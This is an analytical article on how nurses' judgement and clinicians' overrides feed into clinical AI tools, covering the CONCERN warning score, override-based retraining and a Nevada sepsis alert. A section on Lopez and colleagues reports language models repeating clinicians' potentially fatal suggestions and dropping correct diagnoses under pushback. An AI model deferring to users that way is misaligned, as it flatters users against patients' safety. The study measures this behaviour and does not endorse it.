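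Researchers don't seem to have tested any of this with nurses. In the closest trial covered by the scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, an audio chatbot talked to outpatients, and a nurse stepped in when the software detected that a reply was uncertain. The software failed to flag six of the 40 replies that reviewers later considered uncertain or potentially harmful. The nurses responded to the software's flags and had not recorded their own judgement to compare with the chatbot's replies.

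*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* comes closer to measuring how often nurses and AI make the same errors. Nurses and ChatGPT 4o assessed the urgency of the same 1,500 or so children, and the researchers compared both sets of assessments with physicians'. The nurses matched the physicians for 53.1% of the children and ChatGPT for 76.1%. From those two figures alone, the share of children whom both got wrong could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. The researchers have both assessments for every child, so they could count the shared errors without collecting new data.

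## Two hospital tools built on nurses' judgement

Hospitals can also use nurses' judgement to improve or produce a program's output. UCLA Health, a hospital system in Los Angeles, gathers feedback by asking nurses whether a score matches their view of their patients. The CONCERN early warning system estimates how worried nurses are from how often and when they make entries in the patient's record.

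### A yearly survey at UCLA Health

In 2021, UCLA Health added a tool to its electronic record to score how much work each patient's care involves. Charge nurses, who run the shift, use the scores to divide patients fairly among nurses. The scores affect how much of a nurse's time each patient gets, though they aren't treatment recommendations.

UCLA Health staff validate the score every year, according to the hospital system's own account, *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool*. Nurses rank their patients from most to least difficult that day and report the tool's score for each one. The organisers then check whether the scores follow the same order. Nurses have completed 15,000 of these surveys since the launch. The table shows the results from early 2024, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

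| Units | Surveys | Mismatches | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 209 | 29 | 86% |
| Medical, surgical and paediatric | 1,210 | 140 | 88% |
| Perinatal | 48 | 5 | 90% |
| All | 1,467 | 174 | 88% |

The score has passed the hospital's own benchmark of 80% every year, but the match rate was 98% after the first year and has since fallen. Ida Anderson, a director of critical care nursing, thinks "the nurses have thought about other things they need to document". That may be right, but the rate would also fall if the score had become less accurate or if nurses had become more willing to disagree with it.

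Twenty-six nurses volunteered in 2024 to search patients' charts for the causes of the mismatches. They returned at most 112 reviews for the 174 cases. They found late or missing entries, medicines and transfusions that had already finished, patients who had just arrived or left, and no record of psychosocial care. If a nurse spends an hour calming a frightened patient and doesn't record it, the tool can't count that hour. One remedy is for nurses to record more, but UCLA Health introduced the tool partly to reduce documentation.

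Anderson says the validation is meant to find gaps and fix them. But the account includes no specific change to the score and no evidence that the score improved. UCLA Health could test for improvement by calculating the old and new scores for the same patients and comparing both with rankings from nurses who had seen neither. In the current survey, nurses report the tool's scores themselves, so they may already know the scores when they rank their patients, which could influence their rankings.

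Ranking has one advantage over asking whether each score is too low. A nurse who hopes for more staff can't mark all her patients as difficult, because one of them has to come last. But a ranking tests only the order of the scores. Suppose one nurse's patients score 40, 30 and 20, and another's score 80, 60 and 40. Each nurse might agree with the order of her own patients even if the two workloads are the same. A charge nurse who trusted the scores would then give the next patient to the first nurse, although she is no less busy than the second.

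### How CONCERN estimates worry

CONCERN stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains the idea behind it, which is that nurses who are concerned about a patient change how they measure the patient. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, describe a version of the model that used the following information from the past 12 hours:

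- how often nurses recorded vital signs, and whether they did so at unusual times
- comments that nurses attached to those measurements
- whether nurses gave an as-needed medicine or withheld a scheduled one
- whether nurses wrote a note, and whether it mentioned things such as chest pain or an abnormal mental state

The model uses the number of times a nurse recorded the pulse, not the pulse itself. This can reveal problems that the measurements don't show. For example, a nurse may keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold his blood oxygen at a normal level. The readings look fine, but she takes them more often and adds comments about the extra oxygen. Nogueira and Gleason cite another example in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*. Devices that measure blood oxygen through the skin are less accurate in people with darker skin. In research on patients whose low oxygen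 the device missed, nurses were 48% more likely to record that they had contacted a doctor or other provider in the preceding four hours.

CONCERN updates its score every hour and shows it as a coloured icon in the patient list, where doctors can see it too. Green means low risk, yellow means increased risk, and red means the patient is showing signs of getting worse. Clicking the icon shows the factors behind the score. There is no pop-up alarm, because clinicians told the developers that interruptions add to alarm fatigue.

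The nurse often already knows what the score is meant to convey. Its main purpose is to show her concern to the rest of the team, particularly doctors who don't have time to read her notes. In past records, a red score 48 hours before an emergency was about as informative as a high score on standard vital-sign scales six hours before.

In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the frequency of entries adds to vital signs in predicting death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Two of CONCERN's developers worked on the study, which used 63,285 intensive care admissions at 208 American hospitals.

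| Information used | Share of deteriorating patients identified | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| Frequency of entries | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

The combined model did best, so the entries evidently contain information that the vital signs lack. But it missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated, and about three-quarters of its warnings were false. These figures don't measure CONCERN itself, which can also use the time of day and makes a new prediction every hour.

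### The randomised trial

CONCERN's developers tested it in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned whole hospital units to show the score or provide usual care, because if they had assigned individual patients, the same clinician might have looked after patients with and without visible scores. *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (Rossetti, 2026) reports that the trial took place in 74 units at four hospitals between October 2020 and October 2022. The 37 units with the score had 33,024 patients, and the 37 without it had 27,869. Rossetti, who led the trial, is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

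Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports the main results.

| Outcome | Units with CONCERN compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Risk of death in hospital | 35.6% lower |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 24.9% higher |

The death rate was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a difference of four deaths per 1,000 patients. These raw rates imply a 42% reduction. The published 35.6% is the reduction in the instantaneous risk of death, which accounts for how long each patient was in hospital.

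The rise in transfers to intensive care is harder to interpret. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), listed such transfers among the negative outcomes the researchers hoped to reduce. In slides from 2026, Rossetti presents the rise as a benefit, saying that CONCERN "enabled timely ICU transfer". This is plausible, because deaths fell and a doctor who learns of a nurse's concern earlier might well move the patient earlier, but the explanation came after the result.

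The developers support it with two further analyses. The first covered 1,013 hospital stays with an unanticipated transfer, and found that a smaller share of the transferred patients died if they came from units with CONCERN. This could happen even if earlier transfer helped nobody, because the score may have led doctors to transfer some less seriously ill patients, who were more likely to survive anyway.

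The second analysis covered 54 patients who developed sepsis. Each hour between a rise in the score and the transfer was associated with 28% higher odds of death. Compounded over a day, that would multiply the odds by more than 300, which isn't believable as a general rule. The analysis also couldn't show that delay caused the deaths, because the patients who were transferred late may have differed in other ways.

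If the 1,013 transfers were all the transfers in the trial, CONCERN led to about four extra transfers per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the deaths it avoided. That seems well worth it for a hospital with spare intensive care beds. In a hospital without them, an extra transfer could delay another patient's admission.

The trial is much stronger evidence than UCLA Health's survey because it compared patients' outcomes in randomly chosen units. But it tested CONCERN as a whole, and Wan and colleagues note that the training, how staff introduced the tool and the display's design may also have contributed to its success. A trial that gave the comparison units a vital-sign score with the same display and training would show more clearly how much the nurses' entries added. The published results also don't show how often clinicians rejected the score, or whether they were right to.

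### What each method misses

CONCERN takes nurses no extra time to use. Some other warning systems, such as the Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score, ask nurses to record their worry directly. Rossetti and colleagues object that these add to nurses' documentation, but a direct answer is easier to interpret than the pattern of entries CONCERN relies on.

A nurse may take a patient's blood pressure five times because she is new and unsure of the first reading, or because she is experienced and recognises early signs of bleeding. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always possible to tell expert actions from inexperienced ones. A nurse may also be too busy with a very sick patient to record anything until the end of her shift. The 12-hour window lets the model use late entries, but by then the warning may be too late.

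Rossetti's slides include a hypothetical case in which software badly misreads a nurse's decision. The nurse withholds a patient's insulin because his meal hasn't arrived, and gives him crackers. An AI system treats the missing dose as a failure to follow the protocol and recommends the insulin to a junior doctor, who gives it. The patient's blood sugar falls to a critically low level. CONCERN would count the withheld dose as a possible sign of the nurse's concern, which is closer to the truth, but a dose withheld because of a late meal doesn't mean that the patient is getting worse.

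The biggest gap in CONCERN is that nurses have no direct way to report disagreement with its score to the model. Suppose a patient is rated yellow because the night nurse checked him often, and the day nurse finds that he was only anxious about going home. She can ignore the colour or reassure the doctor, but neither action feeds back into the model. Making fewer entries may eventually lower the score, but she would have to monitor him less to do that. UCLA Health's survey records disagreement directly and gives reviewers a specific chart to examine.

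The researchers did have clinicians check some of CONCERN's scores against patients' charts. Columbia University describes the result as 97% agreement "across 265 patients" at a rural community hospital, but Rossetti's slides show that the 97% comes from 36 of 37 reviewed cases, and some patients seem to appear in more than one category. The reviewers looked at only five of the 128 patients who had been green throughout, and disagreed with the score for one. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but a patient the system missed would be among the 128.

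### When nurses respond to the score

Nurses who see a patient's CONCERN score may change how often they check the patient, which changes the data used to calculate the next score. In a simplified example, suppose a patient's score turns yellow after five extra entries in a 12-hour shift. The ward then asks nurses to make six extra checks per shift on every patient with a yellow score.

| Shift | Extra entries because nurses are worried | Extra entries because the patient is yellow | Next colour |
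|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 6 | 0 | Yellow |
| First night | 1 | 6 | Yellow |
| Second day | 0 | 6 | Yellow |

By the second day, nobody is worried, but the patient stays yellow because the colour itself is causing the extra checks. If nurses couldn't see the score, the patient would have turned green after the first night. The doctor may think the nurses are still concerned, when they are only following the ward's rule.

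The real model should be less prone to this than the example. It distinguishes entries made at usual times from those made at unusual times, and a nurse who is only following a rule has little reason to add a comment or withhold a medicine. The developers also limit how many patients can be yellow or red, so the score shouldn't turn half the ward yellow just because nurses start recording more. But a patient who stays yellow only because of the extra checks could take the place of someone whose nurse is worried.

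The opposite effect is more dangerous. If a patient is green, a busy nurse may skip an optional check. That leaves fewer entries, which helps keep the patient green even if they are slowly getting worse. In the protocol, Rossetti and colleagues warn that clinicians might overlook green patients, and say that training encourages staff to treat the score as an addition to their own judgement. They don't discuss how overlooking a patient also means fewer of the entries that could correct the score.

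The trial's results already include these effects, because nurses in the CONCERN units could see the scores. Some of the benefit may have come from extra checks on yellow patients. Any harm from green patients getting less attention didn't cancel the overall reduction in deaths. But the effects could grow as staff get used to the score, and could differ in hospitals with fewer nurses.

The developers anticipated that clinicians would adapt. In their protocol, they planned an early "burn-in" phase to study this, updates to the model between phases, and a final phase in which the score ran without anyone seeing it. The trial differed from the protocol in some ways, such as the number of units. Comparing how often nurses made entries for similar patients with and without visible scores would measure the effect directly. Neither Rossetti's slides nor Columbia University's summary of the trial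 reports such a comparison.

Rossetti now expects AI more generally to change how nurses work and document care. She warns developers not to assume that nursing data stay consistent over time, partly because software can now record care automatically from sound or sensors. She thinks this could greatly reduce nurses' paperwork, but it could also weaken CONCERN's signal. If a sensor records the pulse every minute, the number of entries no longer shows that a nurse decided to check it. In 2021, Rossetti and colleagues predicted that nurses would respond to more automatic monitoring by adding more comments, and said they would adapt the model to new ways of working.

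Updating the model creates another problem if developers use data from wards where staff could see the score. Early treatment can make a true alarm look like a false one, so the new model may learn to ignore warning signs that helped staff save some patients. Developers could avoid this by using data from periods when nobody could see the score, but patients would lose its protection during those periods.

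A survey like UCLA Health's could help monitor CONCERN without hiding the score for long. Once or twice a year, a hospital could ask a sample of nurses how worried they are about each patient before they look at the colours. If the share of yellow patients whose nurses weren't worried kept rising, the score would probably be reflecting its own effect on nurses' checks. The survey would need to cover plenty of green patients, because a nurse may be worried about one of them without the record showing it.

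## Training a system on overrides and corrections

CONCERN gives nurses no direct way to report disagreement to the model, but many older alert systems do. When an alert interrupts a doctor or nurse, they can usually dismiss it and type a reason. If someone reads that reason, the hospital may fix the rule behind the alert, adjust a threshold, rewrite a language model's instructions or retrain a model, or it may do nothing.

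### From a complaint to a repaired rule

Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, kept users' reasons for overriding alerts for use in audits, but didn't send them to the staff who maintained the alerts. A student reading the reasons for research noticed that some users were furious. In response to an alert recommending a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, users had written "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". The patients were already taking a beta blocker, carvedilol, but the drug database listed it as an "alpha/beta blocker" and the rule checked only for plain beta blockers.

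*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such comments could reveal faulty alerts more generally. The alerts came from fixed rules that people had written, which are easier to repair than a trained model. Over 22 months, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments, 36,369 in all. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then checked the first reviewer's conclusions.

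| Verdict | Rules |
|---|---|
| Broken: fired at least once when its own logic said it shouldn't | 62 |
| Could be improved: ignored an important fact in the chart | 13 |
| Not broken | 45 |

The comments revealed faults in 75 rules, or 27% of those in use. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 162 rules with few or no comments. But a rule counted as faulty if it misfired even once, so the figure doesn't show how many alerts were wrong.

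Repairs to the rules varied in how much they reduced alerts. One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a spoiled sample) instead of a number. Repairing the rule cut its alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, even those who used it only as eye drops and didn't need the tests. Excluding eye drops was clearly right, but it hardly changed the number of alerts.

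Aaron and colleagues also looked for a quick way to find the faulty rules. Ranking rules by how often people commented was worse than choosing at random. Only 8 of the top 20 had a fault, when chance would have given about 12. They found 16 using a list of words and punctuation that suggest annoyance, and 17 using a trained classifier. Partners decided that the classifier wasn't worth the extra work. Partners now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the annoyed ones highlighted.

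### When nobody explains

This method works only if people give useful reasons for their overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff typed their own explanation for fewer than 0.5% of them, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". They chose no reason for another 38% of overrides. The most common choice from the menu was "physician approved override", from which a developer can't learn why the physician approved it.

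A better menu of override reasons can show that an override wasn't a disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode 742 times. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They were postponing the decision, so a developer who counted all 742 overrides as rejections would misread most of them.

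Even without good comments, a hospital can start with the alerts that people override most. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) did this at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. They found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in six months. They took the worst alerts to a panel of more than 30 people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff.

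Several of these alerts were for nurses. One prompted them to request a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 138,720 times out of 141,431. The panel blamed the design, because the alert relied on old diagnoses such as depression rather than the reason for admission. Other alerts had high override rates but existed to meet regulations, so the hospital couldn't simply remove them.

Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no fault in its logic and no recent change to it. Interviews pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19. Software that retrained itself on the overrides would have had a record of the rejections but not of their causes. Vanderbilt University Medical Center used machine learning to analyse dismissed alerts. Its *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health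 care teams* (2024) reports that some dismissals there also reflected problems with workflow, education or staffing rather than with the alert.

In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could summarise a year of override comments at Vanderbilt, because reading them by hand is slow in a large hospital. A person can still decide whether a complaint justifies changing the rule.

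### Overrides as preference data

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training the system directly on overrides. They work at a company called Altitude and developed the idea while running a system for patients with long-term illnesses. They borrow a method from chatbot training. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. In a clinic, an override supplies the comparison, because the clinician saw the recommendation and chose something else.

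A rejected recommendation would change the system in four steps:

1. The software records the patient's data, the recommendation, the clinician's response, what she did instead and who she is. It also records how the clinic is organised and paid, and later adds what happened to the patient.
2. A classifier estimates why she overrode the recommendation.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores for the two actions.
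4. The next time a similar patient comes in, the system recommends whichever action now scores highest.

A clinician who changes a recommendation gives the system more information than one who rejects it. If she halves a dose, for example, the drug was probably right and the dose too high.

The second step is the hardest. In Singh and colleagues' main example, the software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for a 67-year-old man with heart failure. These drugs reduce the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. A nurse practitioner rejects the advice and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The table gives three invented reasons why she might do so.

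| Her reason | What went wrong | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| He once had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that these drugs can cause | The advice was bad | The drug's score for patients like him |
| Nobody at the clinic can do the follow-up blood tests | The clinic lacked resources | The clinic's staffing |
| She thinks the drug is only for diabetes | She made a mistake | Her training |

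In each case, the record shows that she rejected the drug and referred the patient. Only the first reason should lower the drug's score. Reviewers in a study by Karen Nanji and colleagues, summarised in HealthExec's *Study*, classed about half of overrides as appropriate, so developers can't assume the first reason is the usual one.

Singh and colleagues propose that the classifier estimate why a clinician overrode the advice, using what she did instead, her past overrides, how her colleagues responded to similar advice, and any reason she selected. Overrides caused by a lack of time or staff would not affect the scores. That is sensible for training, but a hospital should still count these overrides because they may be the easiest to reduce.

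### Scoring the advice and the clinician

The reward model scores an action given the patient and the clinic's circumstances. A second model, the capability model, estimates how well a clinician can judge and carry out a particular kind of care, on a scale from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues combine the two as follows:

chance of preferring B to A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of B − score of A))),

β = β₀ + β₁ × capability.

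The developers have to choose β₀ and β₁, which are both positive numbers. If the drug scores one point more than the referral, a clinician with a β of 2 has a 12% chance of preferring the referral, and a clinician with a β of 0.5 has a 38% chance. To train the models, the system first holds the scores fixed and estimates each clinician's capability from how well the scores predict her choices. Then it holds the capabilities fixed and updates the scores, giving more weight to more capable clinicians. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

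The purpose is to stop the system from dropping good advice that many clinicians find difficult to follow. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer the man to a cardiologist because they have never started the drug, and the other 15, who have experience with it, accept the advice. A system that counted every response equally would learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias and describe their framework as robust to it "by construction".

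That claim is too strong because the result depends on the weights. Suppose the 35 clinicians have a capability of 0.2, the other 15 have 0.9, and each response counts in proportion to its β.

| β₀ and β₁ | Weight of each of the 35 | Weight of each of the 15 | Total for referral | Total for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 77 | 43.5 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 14 | 16.5 |

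In the first row, the system still learns the wrong lesson. The experienced clinicians outweigh the others only if each counts more than 2.3 times as much as each of the others.

The formula also doesn't fit the problem it is meant to solve. It assumes that a less capable clinician chooses more randomly, so if the drug has the higher score, the chance of an override is always below 50%, however low her capability. Yet in Singh and colleagues' own illustration, 80% of early-career nurse practitioners override the advice, because they consistently avoid a drug they don't feel ready to prescribe. The model needs a separate term for this avoidance. Without one, fitting the model to their choices will tend to lower the drug's score.

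Measuring capability by agreement with the reward model is circular, as the researchers acknowledge. A nurse who is right when most of her colleagues are wrong looks incapable, so her corrections count for less. A clinician who accepts every recommendation can look capable if the recommendations mostly match the reward model. If experienced clinicians share a bad habit, the system learns it faster when their corrections get extra weight.

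The proposed remedy is to test the finished reward model against patient outcomes and reject it if the actions it scores higher are associated with worse outcomes. This is a good safeguard in principle, but patients whose clinicians accepted the advice may differ from those whose clinicians rejected it.

The paper proposes a framework and reports no results. Its figures, such as 400 to 600 recommendations per clinician per week, are illustrative estimates. Considering each recommendation for one minute would take seven to ten hours a week, so clinicians would probably answer many without much thought. Singh and colleagues say they are now testing some of the framework's predictions. Until they report results, the most useful part of the paper is probably its list of what to record, especially what the clinician did instead of following a recommendation.

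### Corrections that become rules

A system can also learn from corrections without retraining its model. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which answers questions about a table of 159 records from cancer drug trials. Some answers have to be worked out from the table's entries. For example, the table might list a treatment as "carboplatin + pemetrexed" when the question is which platinum drug patients received.

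When an expert corrects such answers, a language model writes a short program that reproduces the corrected values. If there are enough values, the system holds back 30% of them to test the program. It keeps the program only if it matches at least 90% of the values it was written from and at least 90% of those held back. The system can then use the program to answer later questions of the same kind, and an expert can read the program and reject it.

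The researchers had 1,500 questions of this kind. They gave the system corrections on 299 and tested it on the other 1,201.

| Measure on the 1,201 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for the values | 77.9% | 84.9% |
| Questions with every value right | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Individual values that were right | 84.6% | 92.6% |

The F1 score combines the share of the system's values that were right with the share of the right values that it found. The 7-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.6. Using corrections from only half of the trials still raised accuracy on the other half from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system hadn't simply memorised answers.

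In this experiment, the researchers used the reference answers in place of clinicians' corrections, so every correction was right by the standard used in the test. They took a fifth of the questions from each of 31 kinds for these corrections, so the system received corrections on every kind of question it later faced. Busy clinicians would correct fewer answers, make mistakes and leave some kinds of question uncorrected. The experiment therefore shows that the system can make good use of perfect corrections, but it doesn't show how much the system would gain from clinicians' corrections.

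The test for new programs should offer some protection against careless mistakes in the corrections. If 15% of the corrections were wrong at random, even a perfect program would match only about 85% of them and usually fail. But if an expert made the same mistake every time, a program could reproduce it and pass.

One learned rule made the system much worse on one group of questions, even though the corrections were perfect. The test included 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels in tumours. The system had answered all of them correctly, but after the feedback it applied a rule it had learned for similar questions, and its F1 score on them fell to 5.9%. This drop is hard to see in the average because it reduced the overall gain by only about 1.3 points. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve every learned rule. Whenever the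 system adds a rule, it would also help to rerun questions it used to answer correctly.

### Corrections made in conversation

A clinician can also correct a language model by typing her view into the conversation. This can immediately change the advice for the current patient, but it doesn't change the model for later ones. Lopez and colleagues, from Stanford University and Microsoft, found that models often repeat a clinician's diagnosis back to her. They also measured how much good input helps and whether models repeat dangerous suggestions.

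The researchers tested the model on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It saw each case 20 times alone, 20 times with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a flawed version of that list. The flawed version left out the right diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with poor ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They told the model to analyse the case independently.

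After expert input, the share of runs in which the model listed the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, whereas it fell by 5.4 points after flawed input. All 21 versions of the models improved with expert input. But the expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, so a model could improve simply by copying it. The researchers couldn't separate copying from better reasoning.

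Clinicians rated how much harm each poor next step could do. GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, while the strongest setting of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%. That standard is demanding, since a model with a 10% chance of repeating a step in any one run would repeat it at least once in 88% of sets of 20 runs. But GPT-4o repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of their runs, which is still alarming.

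Two simple measures reduced the problem:

- Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs. Across all the models, the share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32% to 5%. This also removed some good advice, and 73% of the expert's helpful steps remained.
- In three models, they told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, added a statement that she wasn't confident in her reasoning, or did both. The models then repeated far fewer of the steps that could cause mild or moderate harm. The share of potentially fatal steps they repeated at least once fell only from 30% to 24%.

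In another test, the model chose a diagnosis and a simulated clinician then argued for a different one. GPT-4o changed its answer every time when it was wrong and the clinician was right, and 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis. Versions of GPT-5 with extra reasoning changed their answers in only 26% to 28% of cases when they were wrong, and 6% to 7% when they were right. They were better than GPT-4o at telling good corrections from bad, but they rejected most of the good ones.

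Conversations between clinicians and an AI would make risky training data. If a nurse types a wrong diagnosis and accepts the answer when the model repeats it, the record shows that the two agreed, and a system that learns from accepted advice would count this as a success. Lopez and colleagues suggest that models' tendency to agree comes partly from training designed for consumer chatbots. Training a model on clinicians' approval could strengthen that tendency.

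### Few responses and wrong corrections

Feedback doesn't come from a random sample of users or cases. At Partners, more than half of the rules had too few comments to review. At Penda, staff rated under a third of the first version's responses, and almost every rating was a thumbs-up. Developers who trained only on the feedback they received would learn most about common alerts and outspoken users. They could reduce the problem by asking for judgements on a small random sample of recommendations, including some that clinicians accepted.

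Collecting more responses doesn't help if most of the corrections are wrong. A model trained to treat the Kenyan officers' rejections of red alerts as corrections would mostly learn to withhold good advice, because the trial's panel had approved most of the advice the officers rejected. Developers would do better to look for kinds of advice that clinicians reject unusually often, as the Mayo team did, and then find out why by interviewing staff or checking patients' charts.

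Clinicians may also respond differently if the system rates them. Singh and colleagues propose a dashboard that shows supervisors each clinician's estimated capability. A nurse who knows that disagreeing may lower her score has a reason to accept advice she doubts. Her acceptance would then train the system to give the same advice again.

Once a system stops giving a piece of advice, clinicians can no longer correct the omission. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation whose clinicians refer too few patients to heart specialists. The clinicians reject the system's advice to refer, so the system gives it less often. Override rates fall, and the system seems to be improving. Some patients who needed a specialist get worse, but nothing in the data connects this to the missing advice. Singh and colleagues recommend tracking the advice a system no longer gives, comparing it with guidelines,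 and occasionally testing low-scoring advice on cases set aside for the purpose.

### Outcomes that the advice has changed

Developers could train a system on patients' outcomes to avoid learning from clinicians' mistakes, but the system's advice affects those outcomes too. This can make a good warning look useless, as with CONCERN. In the invented example below, 100 patients a year have the same early signs, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment, compared with 10 if treated early. The program warns staff when it predicts a risk of at least 20%, staff treat everyone it warns about, and the developers retrain it each year on the previous year's outcomes.

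| Year | Predicted risk | Warning | Patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10 |

The warnings prevent sepsis in the first year, so the program retrained on that year's data stops giving them, and 30 more patients develop sepsis in the second year. Including older data in the retraining would make the swings from year to year smaller, but the program would still underestimate the risk.

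The developers might try to fix this by training only on patients whose nurses overrode the warning, because those patients weren't treated early. But nurses don't override warnings at random. Suppose they override the warning for the 60 of 100 patients who look well, and 6 of those 60 develop sepsis. The program would learn a risk of 10%, even though 40% of all 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Statistical methods can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but not for how a patient looked if nobody wrote it down.

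Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use at seven hospitals in Connecticut. Every morning, it predicts which patients will go home within a day or two and marks them in green. The average stay fell by 0.67 days after the hospitals adopted it, which is probably good for patients and the hospitals. But if staff prepare a patient's discharge because of the green mark, and he goes home on time, the tool's next training data will include a correct prediction that the tool helped make come true.

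Developers need to record at least which patients' predictions staff saw and what staff did in response. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the tool predicted an outcome or changed it.

### After the update

Even a successful update can make a nurse's checking worse for a while. She may have learned that the old model was reliable for heart patients but overestimated the risks for patients after surgery. The new model may be more accurate overall but make mistakes where the old one didn't, so her sense of when to override it is out of date.

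Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a way to measure this. They take pairs of patients, one of whom died in hospital and one of whom didn't, and check whether each model gave the higher risk to the one who died. Then

compatibility = pairs that both models rank correctly / pairs that the old model ranks correctly.

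If the old model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and the new one 85%, compatibility could be as low as (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80, or about 81%. The better model could therefore misrank nearly a fifth of the pairs that the old one got right.

The researchers also changed the training method to penalise new mistakes of this kind. On past intensive care records, this raised compatibility by 0.019, or about two pairs in every hundred, without a significant loss of accuracy. The improvement is small. The experiment also didn't involve clinicians, so it doesn't show that they would check the updated model better. A simpler option is to tell nurses which kinds of patient the new model handles worse than the old one.

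## Whether nurses are free to reject advice, and the rules that assume they can

A nurse who knows that the software is wrong can protect her patient only if she can act. She may need a colleague's agreement or a doctor's order, and she may worry that her manager will discipline her. American and European rules on medical software nevertheless rely on clinicians to reject bad advice.

### A sepsis alert in Nevada

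Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as hospital protocol required.

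Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys weren't working well enough to clear a large dose of fluid, which could have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* gives a different ending, in which the doctor intervened and the woman received a slow infusion of fluids. If that version is right, fluids were the right treatment, but the protocol would have given them too fast. A hospital spokesperson told Scientific American that the hospital couldn't comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

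The alert only flagged possible sepsis. The protocol called for fluids after such a flag, and the charge nurse ordered Hart to give them. To object, Hart had to disobey a colleague, which is much harder than dismissing a pop-up. He could refuse to give the fluids himself, but he needed a doctor to order something else. If no doctor had been nearby, the patient might have gone untreated for a while, or the charge nurse might have asked someone else to start the fluids. Hart did not have the final authority that, according to HIT Consultant (2026), the American Nurses Association wants nurses to have in all care decisions.

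Neither account establishes whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the alert was right and the mistake was applying the standard protocol to a dialysis patient, so a more accurate AI wouldn't have helped. Both accounts also rely largely on Hart's recollection, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. One incident can't show how often charge nurses insist on following an alert, or how often nurses refuse alerts that turn out to be right. Nurses are also less likely to tell a reporter about a refusal that delayed a patient's antibiotics.

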